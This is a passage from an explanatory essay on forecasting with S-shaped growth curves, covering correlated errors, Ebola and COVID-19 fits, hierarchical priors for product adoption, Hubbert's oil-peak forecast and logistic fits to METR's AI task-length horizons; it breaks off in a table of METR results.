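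*Model averaging for robust extrapolation in evidence synthesis* (2018) reports the same behaviour in a medical example that combines data on adolescents and children. The data barely distinguished some pairs of models, so those with equal prior probabilities ended up with similar posterior probabilities.

The weights also depend on the priors within each model. If a forecaster makes a uniform prior ten times as wide and the added values fit badly, the model's evidence falls to a tenth of its previous value, although its best fit is unchanged. Ruling out impossible values can change the weights just as much. If the forecaster excludes ceilings above 1,000, the Gompertz curve that fits the four readings is no longer allowed, and the best remaining Gompertz curve has about a twentieth of the logistic's likelihood.

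Averaging helps less when the true curve is not among the candidates. Connell, Billig and Phillips (2021) tested this case in *Does Bayesian Model Averaging improve polynomial extrapolations?*, using two functions that no polynomial can reproduce exactly. They generated ten readings with 5% noise from each function, fitted polynomials of several degrees and extrapolated. For the function that declined smoothly, the averaged forecast's intervals had the stated coverage more consistently than those of the polynomial with the most evidence. For the function that rose to infinity beyond the data, both the individual polynomials and their average failed.

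The same difficulty arises for growth curves when the slowdown starts late. Averaging a logistic with a Gompertz would not help the forecaster whose readings stop at 45, because a Gompertz curve slows earlier than a logistic and needs a higher ceiling to look exponential. The forecaster would need to include a model that can start slowing late, such as Richards' model with a large exponent, and that model's weight in the average would come largely from the prior.

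### Errors that carry over

Even with the right curve, an interval can be too narrow if the calculation treats related errors as independent. In a running total, such as the monthly oil figures, an error in one period carries over to every later one. If weekly errors are independent and equally large, the errors in the totals for weeks 19 and 20 have a correlation of 0.97, because they share nineteen weekly errors. Treating those totals as independent counts much of the same information repeatedly. Repeated surveys don't carry errors forward in this way, because each one measures the total afresh. The invented example uses readings like those from repeated surveys, so its standard errors would be too small for a running total.

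Lambert, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models*, calculated how much precision such a mistake invents. They considered errors in which a fraction ρ of each error carries over to the next reading and a new random part is added. For the estimate of a constant level, the true variance exceeds the calculated one by a factor of

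(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

Their simulations suggest that the formula is also a reasonable approximation for a logistic curve unless ρ is very high. The table shows its results for a 95% interval, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Correlation between neighbouring errors, ρ | True standard error relative to the calculated one | Actual coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 74% |
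| 0.8 | 3.0 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 35% |

When the correlation between successive errors is ρ = 0.8, a hundred readings contain about as much information as eleven independent ones. Measuring more often may add little, because errors in readings taken close together tend to be more alike.

Lambert and colleagues also simulated 2,000 readings of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 50, covering nearly the whole climb, with a correlation ρ between errors of 0.8 to 0.975. When they assumed independent errors, the 95% intervals for the growth rate contained the true value in at most 60% of the simulated series at any value of ρ, and less often as ρ rose. When they used a model that allowed for the correlation, coverage was as high as 100%. These percentages are rough because they used only ten series for each value of ρ. The fitted curve had the correct form and the data extended to the plateau,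 so the low coverage came only from assuming independent errors.

### Ebola cases, weekly and cumulative

Carried-over errors mattered in practice during the West African Ebola outbreak, when forecasters often fitted smooth curves to cumulative case counts. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) tested this method on simulated outbreaks in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*. In their model, people moved through four states: susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, and recovered. Chance affected each transition, and the simulated health system reported about a fifth of the cases.

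They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise. They fitted a deterministic version of the model, which leaves out chance, to each outbreak twice, once using the weekly counts and once using the running totals. From each fit, they calculated a 99% interval for the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible.

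Both kinds of data gave estimates of R0 that were about right on average, but the intervals from the running totals were much narrower and contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The smoothness of the running totals also made the fit look excellent and led to a severe underestimate of the reporting noise.

Real data from the outbreak showed the same contrast. The table uses estimates from the 2014 preprint *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*. The noise figures, derived from these estimates, are the typical relative error in a large weekly count beyond ordinary counting noise.

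| | 95% interval for R0, weekly counts | 95% interval for R0, running totals | Estimated noise, weekly counts | Estimated noise, running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.24 | 61% | 15% |
| Liberia | 1.7 to 2.2 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 48% | 14% |
| Sierra Leone | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.25 to 1.31 | 20% | 3% |

Nobody knows the true R0 in these countries, so we cannot tell from the real data which intervals were right. We have reason to distrust the narrower intervals because of simulations in which King and colleagues knew the true R0.

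Sandberg and colleagues say that the cumulative curve is nearly always better to work with in practice, because the calculations are numerically more stable. That may hold for the best estimate, but computing the interval requires a method that allows for the errors that the cumulative totals share. *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R_0 of Ebola* (2016) simulated many outbreaks and took the interval from the spread of their growth estimates, ignoring how closely each curve fitted. With this method, the upper end of the interval for the time scale of growth was 77% above the lower end with cumulative cases and 72% above it with new cases, so the choice of data made little difference.

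### Randomness in the growth itself

King and colleagues give another reason for overconfidence, which switching to weekly counts does not remove. A deterministic model treats every deviation from the curve as measurement error. Measurement error does not affect the outbreak, so reporting too many cases one week does not change how many people fall ill the next. But if an infected person happens to attend a crowded funeral, the extra infections cause further infections. This second kind of randomness, called process noise, changes the growth itself.

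Random shocks to the level accumulate over a long forecast, while measurement errors do not. Suppose a forecaster knows the current level and the average growth rate exactly. If each reading has a measurement error of 10%, the forecast for any future reading is uncertain by 10%, however far ahead it is. If the level instead receives an independent random shock of 10% every week, the uncertainty is 10% after one week, about 20% after four weeks and about 40% after sixteen. A model that treats these shocks as measurement noise will therefore give intervals that widen too slowly.

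With weekly Ebola counts, including process noise hardly changed the intervals for R0. For Liberia, the interval was 1.7 to 2.2 with or without it. The forecasts changed much more. For Sierra Leone, the deterministic model fitted to running totals gave a narrow band of future cases, while the model with process noise, fitted to weekly counts, gave a much wider band that grew over time.

Simulations from a fitted model can also show that the model is wrong. King and colleagues compared 500 simulated outbreaks with the real series for each country. In Guinea and Liberia, case numbers in neighbouring weeks were much more alike than in nearly all the simulations, so the model left out something about how the disease spread. The researchers suggest that the outbreak moved between local hotspots, whereas the model assumed that everyone mixed evenly.

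### Checking an interval before trusting it

One precaution is to fit the data in the form whose errors are closest to independent. For reported cases or sales, that usually means fitting the new cases or sales in each period. *Mid-Epidemic Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (2020) recommends this for logistic and Richards models, because fitting cumulative counts understates uncertainty. But subtracting successive surveys would be a mistake, because it turns independent survey errors into correlated ones. If one survey is too high, the increase before it looks too large and the increase after it looks too small.

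The forecaster can then check for remaining correlation. Lambert and colleagues recommend first fitting the model with independent errors and calculating the residuals, the differences between the readings and the fitted curve. The forecaster then measures how strongly each residual correlates with the one before it, the one two readings earlier, and so on. Strong correlation means that either the curve or the noise model is wrong. The forecaster should change the curve if it is at fault, but if the measurement errors are correlated, refitting the model with correlated errors will give more realistic intervals.

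This check needs a reasonably long series. With independent errors, a correlation estimated from n residuals varies by chance by about 1/√n, which is 0.16 for 39 weekly counts but 0.41 for six annual ones. The check also cannot detect a brake that has not yet acted. In the delayed-brake example, the best-fitting curve without a ceiling matches the data exactly, so every residual is zero.

The most direct test is to make the forecast again from past dates and compare it with what happened next:

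1. Choose a past date and remove all later data, including later corrections to earlier figures.
2. Repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of curve and priors, and record the intervals for several horizons.
3. Move to a later date and repeat.
4. For each horizon, count how often the intervals contained the actual value.

Coverage calculated on the data used for the fit shows how well an interval describes past scatter, so it cannot replace a check against later data. Liyanage and colleagues report this coverage among their measures of fit for epidemic models.

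In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) checked published forecasts of daily COVID-19 deaths in US states from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre whose projections White House officials cited. They counted the states whose actual death toll fell within the 95% interval forecast one day ahead.

| Date of outcome, 2020 | States within the 95% interval |
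|---|---|
| 30 March to 2 April, initial model | 24% to 49% |
| 4 to 29 April, updated models | 74% to 100% |
| 2 May, major revision | 45% |

Coverage improved in April because the intervals were much wider, not because the central forecasts were more accurate. When the May revision narrowed the intervals, coverage fell sharply again. Marchant and colleagues evaluated the model's forecasts without examining how it produced them, so their results do not show whether the curve or the noise model caused the poor coverage.

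Coverage can also differ greatly between forecast horizons, so checking only next-day forecasts can miss most of the problem. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) examined forecasts of daily deaths in New York State. For one model, labelled UT, 14.6% of outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals one day ahead, compared with 67.5% fourteen days ahead.

Forecasters of new products have had less opportunity to learn from such tests. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, note that the literature rarely gives prediction intervals. A single product also yields few independent tests, because forecasts from successive years share most of their data and often miss together. If ten forecasts were independent, correct 95% intervals would miss three or more outcomes only about 1% of the time. When the forecasts share data, that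 many misses is weaker evidence that the intervals are too narrow. While a product is still growing, forecasters can use its past sales to test forecasts of the next year's sales, but to test forecasts of the ceiling they need other series that have already levelled off.

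## Using evidence from outside the series

Series that have already levelled off can show how high and how fast similar quantities grew, as well as test a forecasting method. A forecaster may also have an independent estimate of the ceiling L, or know the growth rate k from how the process works. The value of this outside evidence depends on what the early readings leave uncertain.

### A limit or estimate for the ceiling

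Early readings constrain the ceiling, L, least, so outside evidence about the ceiling helps most. In the invented example with four readings up to 12% maturity, the standard error of the inflection date is 1.7 time units of 1/k. Knowing L exactly reduces it to 0.09, and even a rough outside estimate, with a standard error of 0.5 in ln L, reduces it to 0.57.

The simplest evidence is the size of the population, because an epidemic wave cannot infect more people than the population contains. Sandberg and colleagues tighten this limit with the basic reproduction number, R0. If everyone mixes at random, a population of P reaches herd immunity after P(1 − 1/R0) infections. Active cases then start to fall, but new infections continue, so the final total is higher. In the plain SIR model, it is 58% of the population for an R0 of 1.5 and 94% for an R0 of 3. Sandberg and colleagues point out that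 early estimates of R0 for a new disease are highly uncertain, but the final total varies by a factor of only 1.6 between these two values. Forecasts of reported cases are less certain, because they also depend on how many infections go unreported.

*The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) reports that most researchers recommend estimating the market size for a new product separately, from surveys of buyers' intentions, population data or managers' judgment. Stated intentions need correcting before they can serve as a ceiling. *Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings* compares ratings from a mail survey, sent a few weeks before a launch, with what consumers then bought. Its model converts the ratings into expected purchases. Sales also depended significantly on how the company promoted and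 distributed the product.

For a natural resource such as oil, the outside estimate is the amount that producers can eventually extract.

A limit has to apply to the quantity in the series. The number of households limits how many can adopt television, but not how many sets they buy, because households buy second sets and replacements. A forecaster who has a sound ceiling from outside the series can calculate maturity directly. Tátrai and Várallyay's rule is to trust a forecast once growth has passed a third of the ceiling, and Sandberg and colleagues think this rule might be reliable only when the forecaster has such a ceiling.

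### A growth rate known from the mechanism

A brewer may know from earlier cultures how fast a yeast strain divides, and so know k before the new culture starts. Knowing k also makes the estimate of the ceiling more precise. But the four readings already determine k to within 6%, so the outside value has to be more precise than that to help much.

| Standard error of the outside estimate of k | Standard error of ln L |
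|---|---|
| No outside estimate | 1.41 |
| 10% | 1.23 |
| 5% | 0.98 |
| 2% | 0.68 |
| k known exactly | 0.54 |

The simulation by Sandberg and colleagues, described earlier, corresponds to the last row because it fixed k at its true value. A laboratory might come close to knowing k that precisely, but consumer products' growth rates vary far too much for other products to provide such a precise value. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) examined 32 durables and reported coefficients of imitation (q, the Bass model's counterpart of k) from 0.05 for fluorescent lamps to 0.67 for food processors. Growth rates from other products are useful mainly before the first sales figures arrive.

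### Hierarchical estimation, step by step

A forecaster with records of similar cases could treat them as identical to the new one, or ignore them. A hierarchical model is a compromise that uses the data to decide how similar the cases are. It works as follows:

1. Give each case its own growth curve, with its own ceiling, growth rate and inflection date.
2. Assume that these parameters come from a shared distribution. For the ceilings, ln L could be normally distributed across cases, with mean μ and standard deviation τ.
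3. Put priors on μ and τ, and fit all the cases together. The differences between cases determine τ, after allowing for the noise in each series.
4. For a new case with no data, use the shared distribution as the prior.
5. As the new case's data arrive, update its parameters by Bayes' rule.

Statisticians call this borrowing information. The model pulls a case's estimates towards the shared mean if its series is short or noisy, but leaves them close to the case's own data if the series is long and clear. If the earlier cases differ greatly, τ is large and the pull is weak.

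The last step is simple if both the prior and the data's information about ln L are approximately normal. Let x be the estimate of ln L from the new series alone and s its standard error. Each source gets a weight proportional to its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

posterior mean = (μ/τ² + x/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

The posterior variance is 1/(1/τ² + 1/s²).

Suppose earlier cases had a typical ceiling of 60, with τ = 0.5, so about 95% of their ceilings lay between 23 and 160. The new case, from the invented example, has a true ceiling of 100. To isolate the effect of the weights, assume its readings fall exactly on the true curve, so the estimate from the series alone is 100 at every stage.

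| Maturity at last reading | Standard error of ln L from the series | Weight on the series | Combined estimate of L | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No readings | – | 0% | 60 | 23 to 160 |
| 12% | 1.41 | 11% | 64 | 25 to 160 |
| 27% | 0.43 | 57% | 81 | 42 to 153 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 91% | 95 | 71 to 129 |

At 12% maturity, the forecast depends almost entirely on the record of earlier cases. It is still much better than a forecast from the series alone, whose approximate 95% range runs from 6 to 1,600. The shared distribution also supplies the upper tail that the likelihood lacks. By the inflection point, the earlier cases hardly affect the forecast.

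The example treats μ and τ as known. With n earlier cases whose ceilings are known exactly, the estimate of μ has a standard error of τ/√n. The estimate of τ is uncertain by about 35% with five cases and 11% with forty. A full hierarchical fit includes both uncertainties, so its intervals are wider when there are few earlier cases.

### What 213 earlier fits say about a new product

Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, applied this approach to the Bass model. They used sales of dissimilar products to set two stages of priors. The first describes how the parameters vary between products, and the second expresses uncertainty about that variation. Before launch, the forecast is the average of the first-stage distribution. It then adapts to the new product as sales come in. Lenk and Rao contrast this with methods that give reasonable forecasts only after the inflection point.

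Published parameter estimates are often available when earlier sales series are not. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. They related the estimates to the type of innovation, the country, the model and the estimation method, and then used a Bayesian scheme to combine the result with data on a new product. They also examined the effect of several researchers having analysed the same data, which means the 213 applications contain less information than 213 separate products would.

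Kohli and colleagues report the averages from that study as p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. *Cross-national "Laws" and Differences in Market Response* (Farley and Lehmann, 1994) gives 0.02 and 0.35 after adjusting for differences between the applications. These differences explain only 32% of the variation in p and 42% in q, so a prior based on the averages should be wide. A forecaster can adjust the average for a specific case. For example, estimates of p were much higher in Europe than in the United States, possibly because most products were launched in America first and European buyers copied Americans.

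The choice of average can change the forecast substantially. Kohli and colleagues' own products averaged p = 0.0076 and q = 0.28, which they call similar to the earlier pooled averages. But in the Bass model, sales peak 6 years after launch with the pooled averages and nearly 13 years with theirs. If 10,000 people have bought a product after two years, the pooled averages imply a ceiling of about 118,000 buyers, and theirs imply about 499,000. A forecaster who fixes p and q at published averages and calculates the ceiling from early sales can therefore be wrong by a factor of four, and the error would not show in the fit.

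More specific evidence can narrow the prior. Kohli and colleagues measured each product's incubation time, from the last patent before launch to the first substantial sales. It averaged 8.3 years and ranged from zero years for the electric knife to 23 for the dishwasher. Products with a longer incubation time also took longer to reach peak sales, with a correlation of 0.68. Incubation time is known at launch, unlike sales, and adding it to a Bayesian model significantly improved forecasts early in the life cycle.

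When launches are frequent, a company can build the prior from its own records. *A Bayesian model for prelaunch sales forecasting of recorded music* covers a market where several hundred albums appear each month. Its hierarchical logistic model combines the sales of earlier albums with what is known about a new one before release, and it can be used without knowing the number of eventual buyers.

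In their 2026 survey, Langrené and colleagues recommend priors based on similar product categories or expert opinion, but their formula puts a prior only on p and q, not on the ceiling, where a prior is needed most. They also describe a 2025 model by Yang and colleagues, intended for cases with little historical data, that represents expert beliefs with "belief degrees" instead of probabilities. This changes how a forecaster expresses an opinion but does not make the opinion better informed. The PROLONG projections of wind and solar power, also from 2026, draw on the records of many countries.

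### Choosing comparable cases

Even the most similar earlier product can be a poor guide to when sales will peak. *Forecasting the penetration of a new product* uses black-and-white television as prior information for colour television, an obvious pairing, but in Kohli and colleagues' data black-and-white sets took 26 years from launch to peak sales and colour sets took 14.

Goodwin and colleagues tested forecasting by analogy on American consumer electronics. They fitted the Bass model to sales up to 1995 for 23 products launched before that year, and forecast the sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. The four methods they compared, with several variants, all tended to give large percentage errors. Published average parameters gave less accurate forecasts than parameters estimated from the researchers' own data. With those data, averaging several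 analogies was more accurate than relying on the most similar one, but using more than five or six improved accuracy only slightly.

The hierarchical model explains this pattern. If cases vary around a common mean with standard deviation τ, then the average of n earlier cases misses a new one by about

τ √(1 + 1/n)

The forecast error has a standard deviation of 1.41τ with one analogy and 1.10τ with five, where τ is the standard deviation between products. It can never fall below τ, because averaging reduces the effect of the earlier products' peculiarities but not the new product's. Additional analogies may also be less similar, which would raise τ.

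Goodwin and colleagues cite research showing that people who choose analogies by judgment favour cases that are recent, easy to recall or only superficially similar, and that they tend to keep their first choice even after seeing a better one. Recent products have short sales histories, and Bass models fitted to short histories tend to overestimate q and underestimate p. A recent analogy can therefore pass these errors on to the new forecast. An older product avoids this problem, but buyers may have changed since its launch.

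A badly chosen comparison set can be worse than none if its members closely resemble one another. Suppose the earlier cases had a typical ceiling of 40 with τ = 0.3, while the new case has a ceiling of 100. If the new case's readings again fall exactly on the true curve, the 95% interval is 23 to 74 at 12% maturity and 33 to 87 at 27%, both of which exclude the true ceiling. The interval doesn't include it until the inflection point, where it runs from 62 to 108.

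The forecaster can check for such a conflict by dividing the gap between the two estimates of ln L by its expected size, √(τ² + s²). The ratio is 0.6 at 12% maturity, 1.7 at 27% and 2.7 at 50%. A ratio above 2 is a clear warning, but here it appears only when half the growth is over. Before that, the main protection is a wider prior, or one with heavier tails than the normal distribution, which the data can outweigh sooner.

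### Records that contain only successes

Comparison sets often leave out failures. Kohli and colleagues restricted their sample to successful durables. They explained that data on failures are harder to find, that managers assume their product will succeed and want to know how it will sell if it does, and that the restriction makes the results comparable with earlier studies.

The second reason is a good defence of a forecast that is conditional on success. A factory planner can reasonably ask how much capacity a successful product would need. An investor deciding whether to fund the product also needs the probability of failure, which a sample of successes cannot provide. The forecaster can estimate that probability separately and use it to weight the forecasts for success and failure in a combined forecast.

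Goodwin and colleagues excluded potential analogies to which they could not fit a Bass model with sensible parameters, arguing that a manager could also screen out such products before forecasting. A manager can screen past products this way, but cannot know whether the new one will follow a Bass curve. If a fifth of past products did not, a prior based only on the other four fifths leaves out the possibility that the new product will not either.

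Countries can also drop out of a sample for reasons related to growth. In *Pooling Multi-country Data*, a set of slides on a later project, Islam and Meade note that they were collecting data from 150 countries but would end up analysing only about 70. They warn that ignoring this selection would bias the estimates. For instance, if the missing countries are poorer and adopt more slowly, the pooled curve will be too optimistic for them.

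### Pooling countries with short series

Different countries often adopt the same technology a few years apart, so their records are closer comparisons than records of different products. Islam, Fiebig and Meade (2002) pooled such records to forecast digital mobile phones and ISDN connections in 16 countries each, and fax connections in 38. Using the Gompertz curve, they compared four ways of pooling series that had only five or six observations on average. The pooled forecasts were more accurate than a naive benchmark and, where individual fits were available, more accurate than those fits.

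Two of the four methods assume that all countries share a growth coefficient. The first estimates each country's ceiling freely, while the second makes it depend on national income, connection charges, call charges and the size of the market at introduction. According to Islam and Meade's slides, the second method forecast mobile phones better up to three years ahead. The first was better at four years ahead, which they associate with not having to forecast income and prices.

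The slides also list the ceilings for mobile phones in eleven European countries, alongside the number of mobile phones per 100 people in 1998.

| | Ceiling estimated freely | Ceiling based on national characteristics | Mobile phones in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 11.5 | 106.6 | 51.1 |
| Italy | 0.5 | 84.1 | 29.7 |
| United Kingdom | 9.5 | 34.6 | 23.2 |
| Germany | 5.1 | 11.9 | 16.6 |

In all eleven countries, the freely estimated ceiling was below the 1998 figure, though that figure may include analogue phones. The ceiling based on national characteristics was below the 1998 figure only in Germany. Sharing a growth coefficient was evidently not enough, because each country's ceiling still depended on its own five or six observations. Sharing information about the ceilings as well made them more plausible, but even the British estimate of 34.6 was far too low, since mobile phones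 eventually outnumbered people there. All the countries were at an early stage, so none of the pooled data showed where growth would end.

### Forty COVID-19 curves

*Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (Lee, Lei and Mallick, 2020) pooled the cumulative case counts of 40 countries from 22 January to 14 May 2020. It modelled each country's counts with a Richards curve, whose ceiling, growth rate and timing came from normal distributions shared across countries. The means of these distributions could depend on 45 national characteristics, such as testing, age and distance from China.

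They compared three versions: separate fits for each country, a pooled model without the national characteristics, and a pooled model with them. They held back the last 2 to 28 days of data and used each version to forecast them. Both pooled models had a lower mean squared error than the separate fits at every horizon, and their advantage tended to grow at longer horizons. The national characteristics made little difference.

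This is good evidence that pooling helped over four weeks, although the measure gives most weight to the largest epidemics. A 10% error for the United States, which had 1.4 million cases, adds about 32 times as much to the measure as a 10% error for Russia, which had 252,000.

The long-range forecasts were much too low. The pooled model with national characteristics forecast final totals of 1,760,569 cases for the United States and 503,271 for Brazil. The United States passed its forecast total around the end of May and passed two million cases in June. Brazil passed one million the same month. Sandberg and colleagues list this study among early forecasts that took the known fitting problems into account but were still too optimistic.

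The model's estimate of the American total was too low even for the first wave. *A Multi-Period Curve Fitting Model for Short-Term Prediction of the COVID-19 Spread* identifies four significant American waves, the first from mid-March to mid-May 2020 and the second from mid-June. The United States exceeded its forecast total about two weeks before the second wave began, although the estimate implied that the country had already reached 81% of its ceiling by 14 May. The model described a single wave, and perhaps nobody could have known that more would follow. Those later waves explain most of the eventual gap between the forecast and the actual total.

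Pooling could not correct this because the 40 countries were all in the first months of the same pandemic. Some countries' curves, such as China's, had flattened after strict measures, and none had yet gone through several waves. The shared distribution will not include a slow decline or a second wave if every series lacks it.

The model's assumptions could also make its intervals too narrow. It treated the errors in cumulative counts as independent, with the same variance in every country from Malaysia to the United States. It also assumed that the ceilings were normally distributed, although the estimates ranged from under 10,000 cases to 1.76 million. A normal distribution wide enough to include the United States barely constrains a small country's ceiling and even allows negative values. A distribution for ln L, as in the worked example, would have suited this range better.

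Lee and colleagues acknowledged that forecasts early in a pandemic can be premature and that new information would change theirs. They argued that this should not discourage prediction when the need is urgent. Their four-week comparison supports using pooled forecasts for short-term planning. Past pandemics that had run their full course, such as the 1918 influenza, which came in several waves, would have been a better comparison for the final total.

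## Two forecasts tested by later data: oil production and AI task length

The best-known forecast to take its ceiling from outside the series concerns American oil. In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, presented *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* to a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute. He reasoned that annual production of a finite resource starts at zero and eventually returns to zero, and that the area under its curve is the total amount ever extracted. He took this total, the ceiling L, from estimates of how much oil was recoverable. He then drew a curve by hand that continued past production and enclosed the right area. (He adopted the logistic formula in later work.)

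### How the assumed total set the date

Hubbert forecast that United States oil production would peak around 1965 if the total ever produced was 150 billion barrels, or around 1970 if it was 200 billion. For the world, he assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and forecast a peak around 2000.

A logistic curve gives similar dates and shows how they depend on the assumed ceiling. By 1956 the United States had produced about 52.5 billion barrels and was adding 2.5 billion a year, or 4.8% of the running total y. That percentage equals k(1 − u), so the assumed ceiling L determines the maturity u, then the growth rate k, and then the wait until the peak, (1/k) ln(L/y − 1). With a ceiling of 150 billion barrels, u is 35%, k is 7.3% per year and the wait is about eight years.

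| | Assumed total, billion barrels | Share already produced | Hubbert's peak | Peak of a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, lower total | 150 | 35% | about 1965 | 1964 |
| United States, higher total | 200 | 26% | about 1970 | 1972 |
| World | 1,250 | 7% | about 2000 | 1994 |

Raising the estimated American total by a third moved Hubbert's predicted peak by only five years. As in the four-reading example, the date depended only weakly on the ceiling, so it was fairly safe to forecast.

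### The right date from the wrong total

American crude oil production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day. By 2008 it had fallen to 5 million, and the 1970 peak still looked final. Then producers combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing to extract oil from shale, and production passed the 1970 record in 2018. It averaged about 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, roughly 40% above the 1970 peak.

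The country has now produced about 250 billion barrels, so even Hubbert's higher total was too low. If he had known in 1956 that the total would reach at least 300 billion, say, the logistic calculation would have put the peak around 1983, further from the actual peak in 1970. The 1970 peak therefore supports his forecast of when the first peak would come, but it doesn't confirm the total he assumed.

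It is geologically reasonable to defend the forecast as one about conventional oil, because shale oil is a different resource with its own curve. But a forecaster in 1956 could not have known which later sources of oil to exclude, and someone planning for the country's oil supply needs the sum of both curves.

Hubbert's world forecast was less accurate. His curve peaked at 12.5 billion barrels a year, a rate the world passed in the late 1960s. The world produced about 25 billion barrels in 2000 and about 30 billion in 2024. Cumulative production has also passed 1,250 billion barrels, the total under his curve. Much of the error in the peak's height came from how he drew the curve. A logistic curve with the same total that continued the growth of the mid-1950s would have peaked at about 21 billion barrels a year.

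### Later predictions of a world peak

Forecasts of when world oil production would peak kept changing. In 1974 Hubbert expected a peak around 1995 if trends continued. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère forecast in *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998) that conventional production would start to decline within about ten years. Kenneth Deffeyes, a geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, chose late 2005. The Energy Watch Group, a German research network, said in 2007 that production had peaked in 2006, and expected it to fall from 81 million barrels a day to 58 million by 2020. Production in 2020 was far higher, even though the pandemic had cut demand.

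The predictions look better if they apply only to conventional crude. The International Energy Agency concluded in 2010 that conventional production had probably peaked in 2006. But most people who worried about a peak were concerned with total oil supply, since refineries can use shale oil too.

In *Testing Hubbert* (2007), Adam Brandt tested the shape of the curve on production records from 139 regions, ranging from American states to continents. He fitted six models to each region, some symmetric and some not. No single shape suited all the regions, and production typically rose faster than it later fell.

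Forecasters often estimate total production by doubling the amount produced up to the peak, which assumes that the curve is symmetric. If the decline is slow, this estimate is too low. The United States had produced about 95 billion barrels by the end of 1970. Doubling that gives 190 billion, a quarter less than the country has already extracted. Even a forecaster who recognised the 1970 peak immediately and measured it perfectly would have underestimated the ceiling with this method.

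### A ceiling for AI task length

The second forecast estimated its ceiling from the series itself. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, has each model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model spends on it. From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

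In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve by least squares to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so by this fit the fastest growth was already over.

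They do not state the fitted ceiling, but it can be estimated roughly from METR's data. On the original set of tasks, the horizon was 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve must therefore have been slightly above 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the ceiling was about three and a half hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, would then have been at about four fifths of the ceiling. As with early fits of product adoption, the estimated ceiling was not far above the last observation.

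### Raw minutes or logarithms

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizon in minutes. This choice changes how much each model affects the fit. A 10% error is 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but only about half a minute for GPT-4, which has a horizon of 5.4 minutes. After squaring, the first error counts about a thousand times as much as the second, whereas on a logarithmic scale they count equally.

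The raw fit therefore depends almost entirely on the models of the last year or so. To match them, a logistic curve with that ceiling and inflection date has to double roughly every three months in its early phase, more than twice as fast as METR's long-run trend. The curve gives GPT-4 a task length of well under a minute, which is wrong by a factor of ten or more, but the error in minutes is too small to have much effect on a least-squares fit to raw minutes.

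Logarithms seem to suit the data better, judging by METR's confidence intervals. The interval runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both extend about a factor of two either side of the estimate, so the noise is roughly proportional to the horizon. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is also much wider than the bend in the curve that determines the ceiling.

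Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They note that the comparison is unfair, because METR minimised errors in the logarithm of task length, while they minimised errors in minutes. They also note that they fitted and evaluated all their estimates on the same data. A rough calculation from METR's horizons gives an error below 100 for an exponential fitted to raw minutes, so most of the gap comes from the choice of scale, and some of the rest comes from the logistic's third parameter.

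### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of two capabilities, each following its own logistic curve. One is the base model's capability, and the other comes from training models to reason step by step before answering, which started with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024.

They prove that a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially before the first point, keeps growing at a declining rate until the last, and then levels off. A series made of such curves can look like one exponential as long as a new curve speeds up when the previous one slows. When they fitted the model to METR's data, the inflection point of base capability fell on 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning on 6 June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then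 flattened.

This is a plausible account of how an exponential could end, but it is hard to test because any growth beyond the forecast might come from a third component. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, writing that progress will plateau without further breakthroughs, that judging whether to expect one requires knowledge of the field, and that it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone". They present their analysis as a reason to doubt exponential forecasts, not as a rigorous forecast of their own. A later conference version, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but its abstract repeats that disclaimer.

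### What METR measured next

The single logistic curve was out of date before the paper appeared, because METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, with a time horizon of 4.8 hours on the original tasks.

| Model | Set of tasks | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, last model in the fit | Original | 2.9 hours | 1.4 to 6.9 hours |
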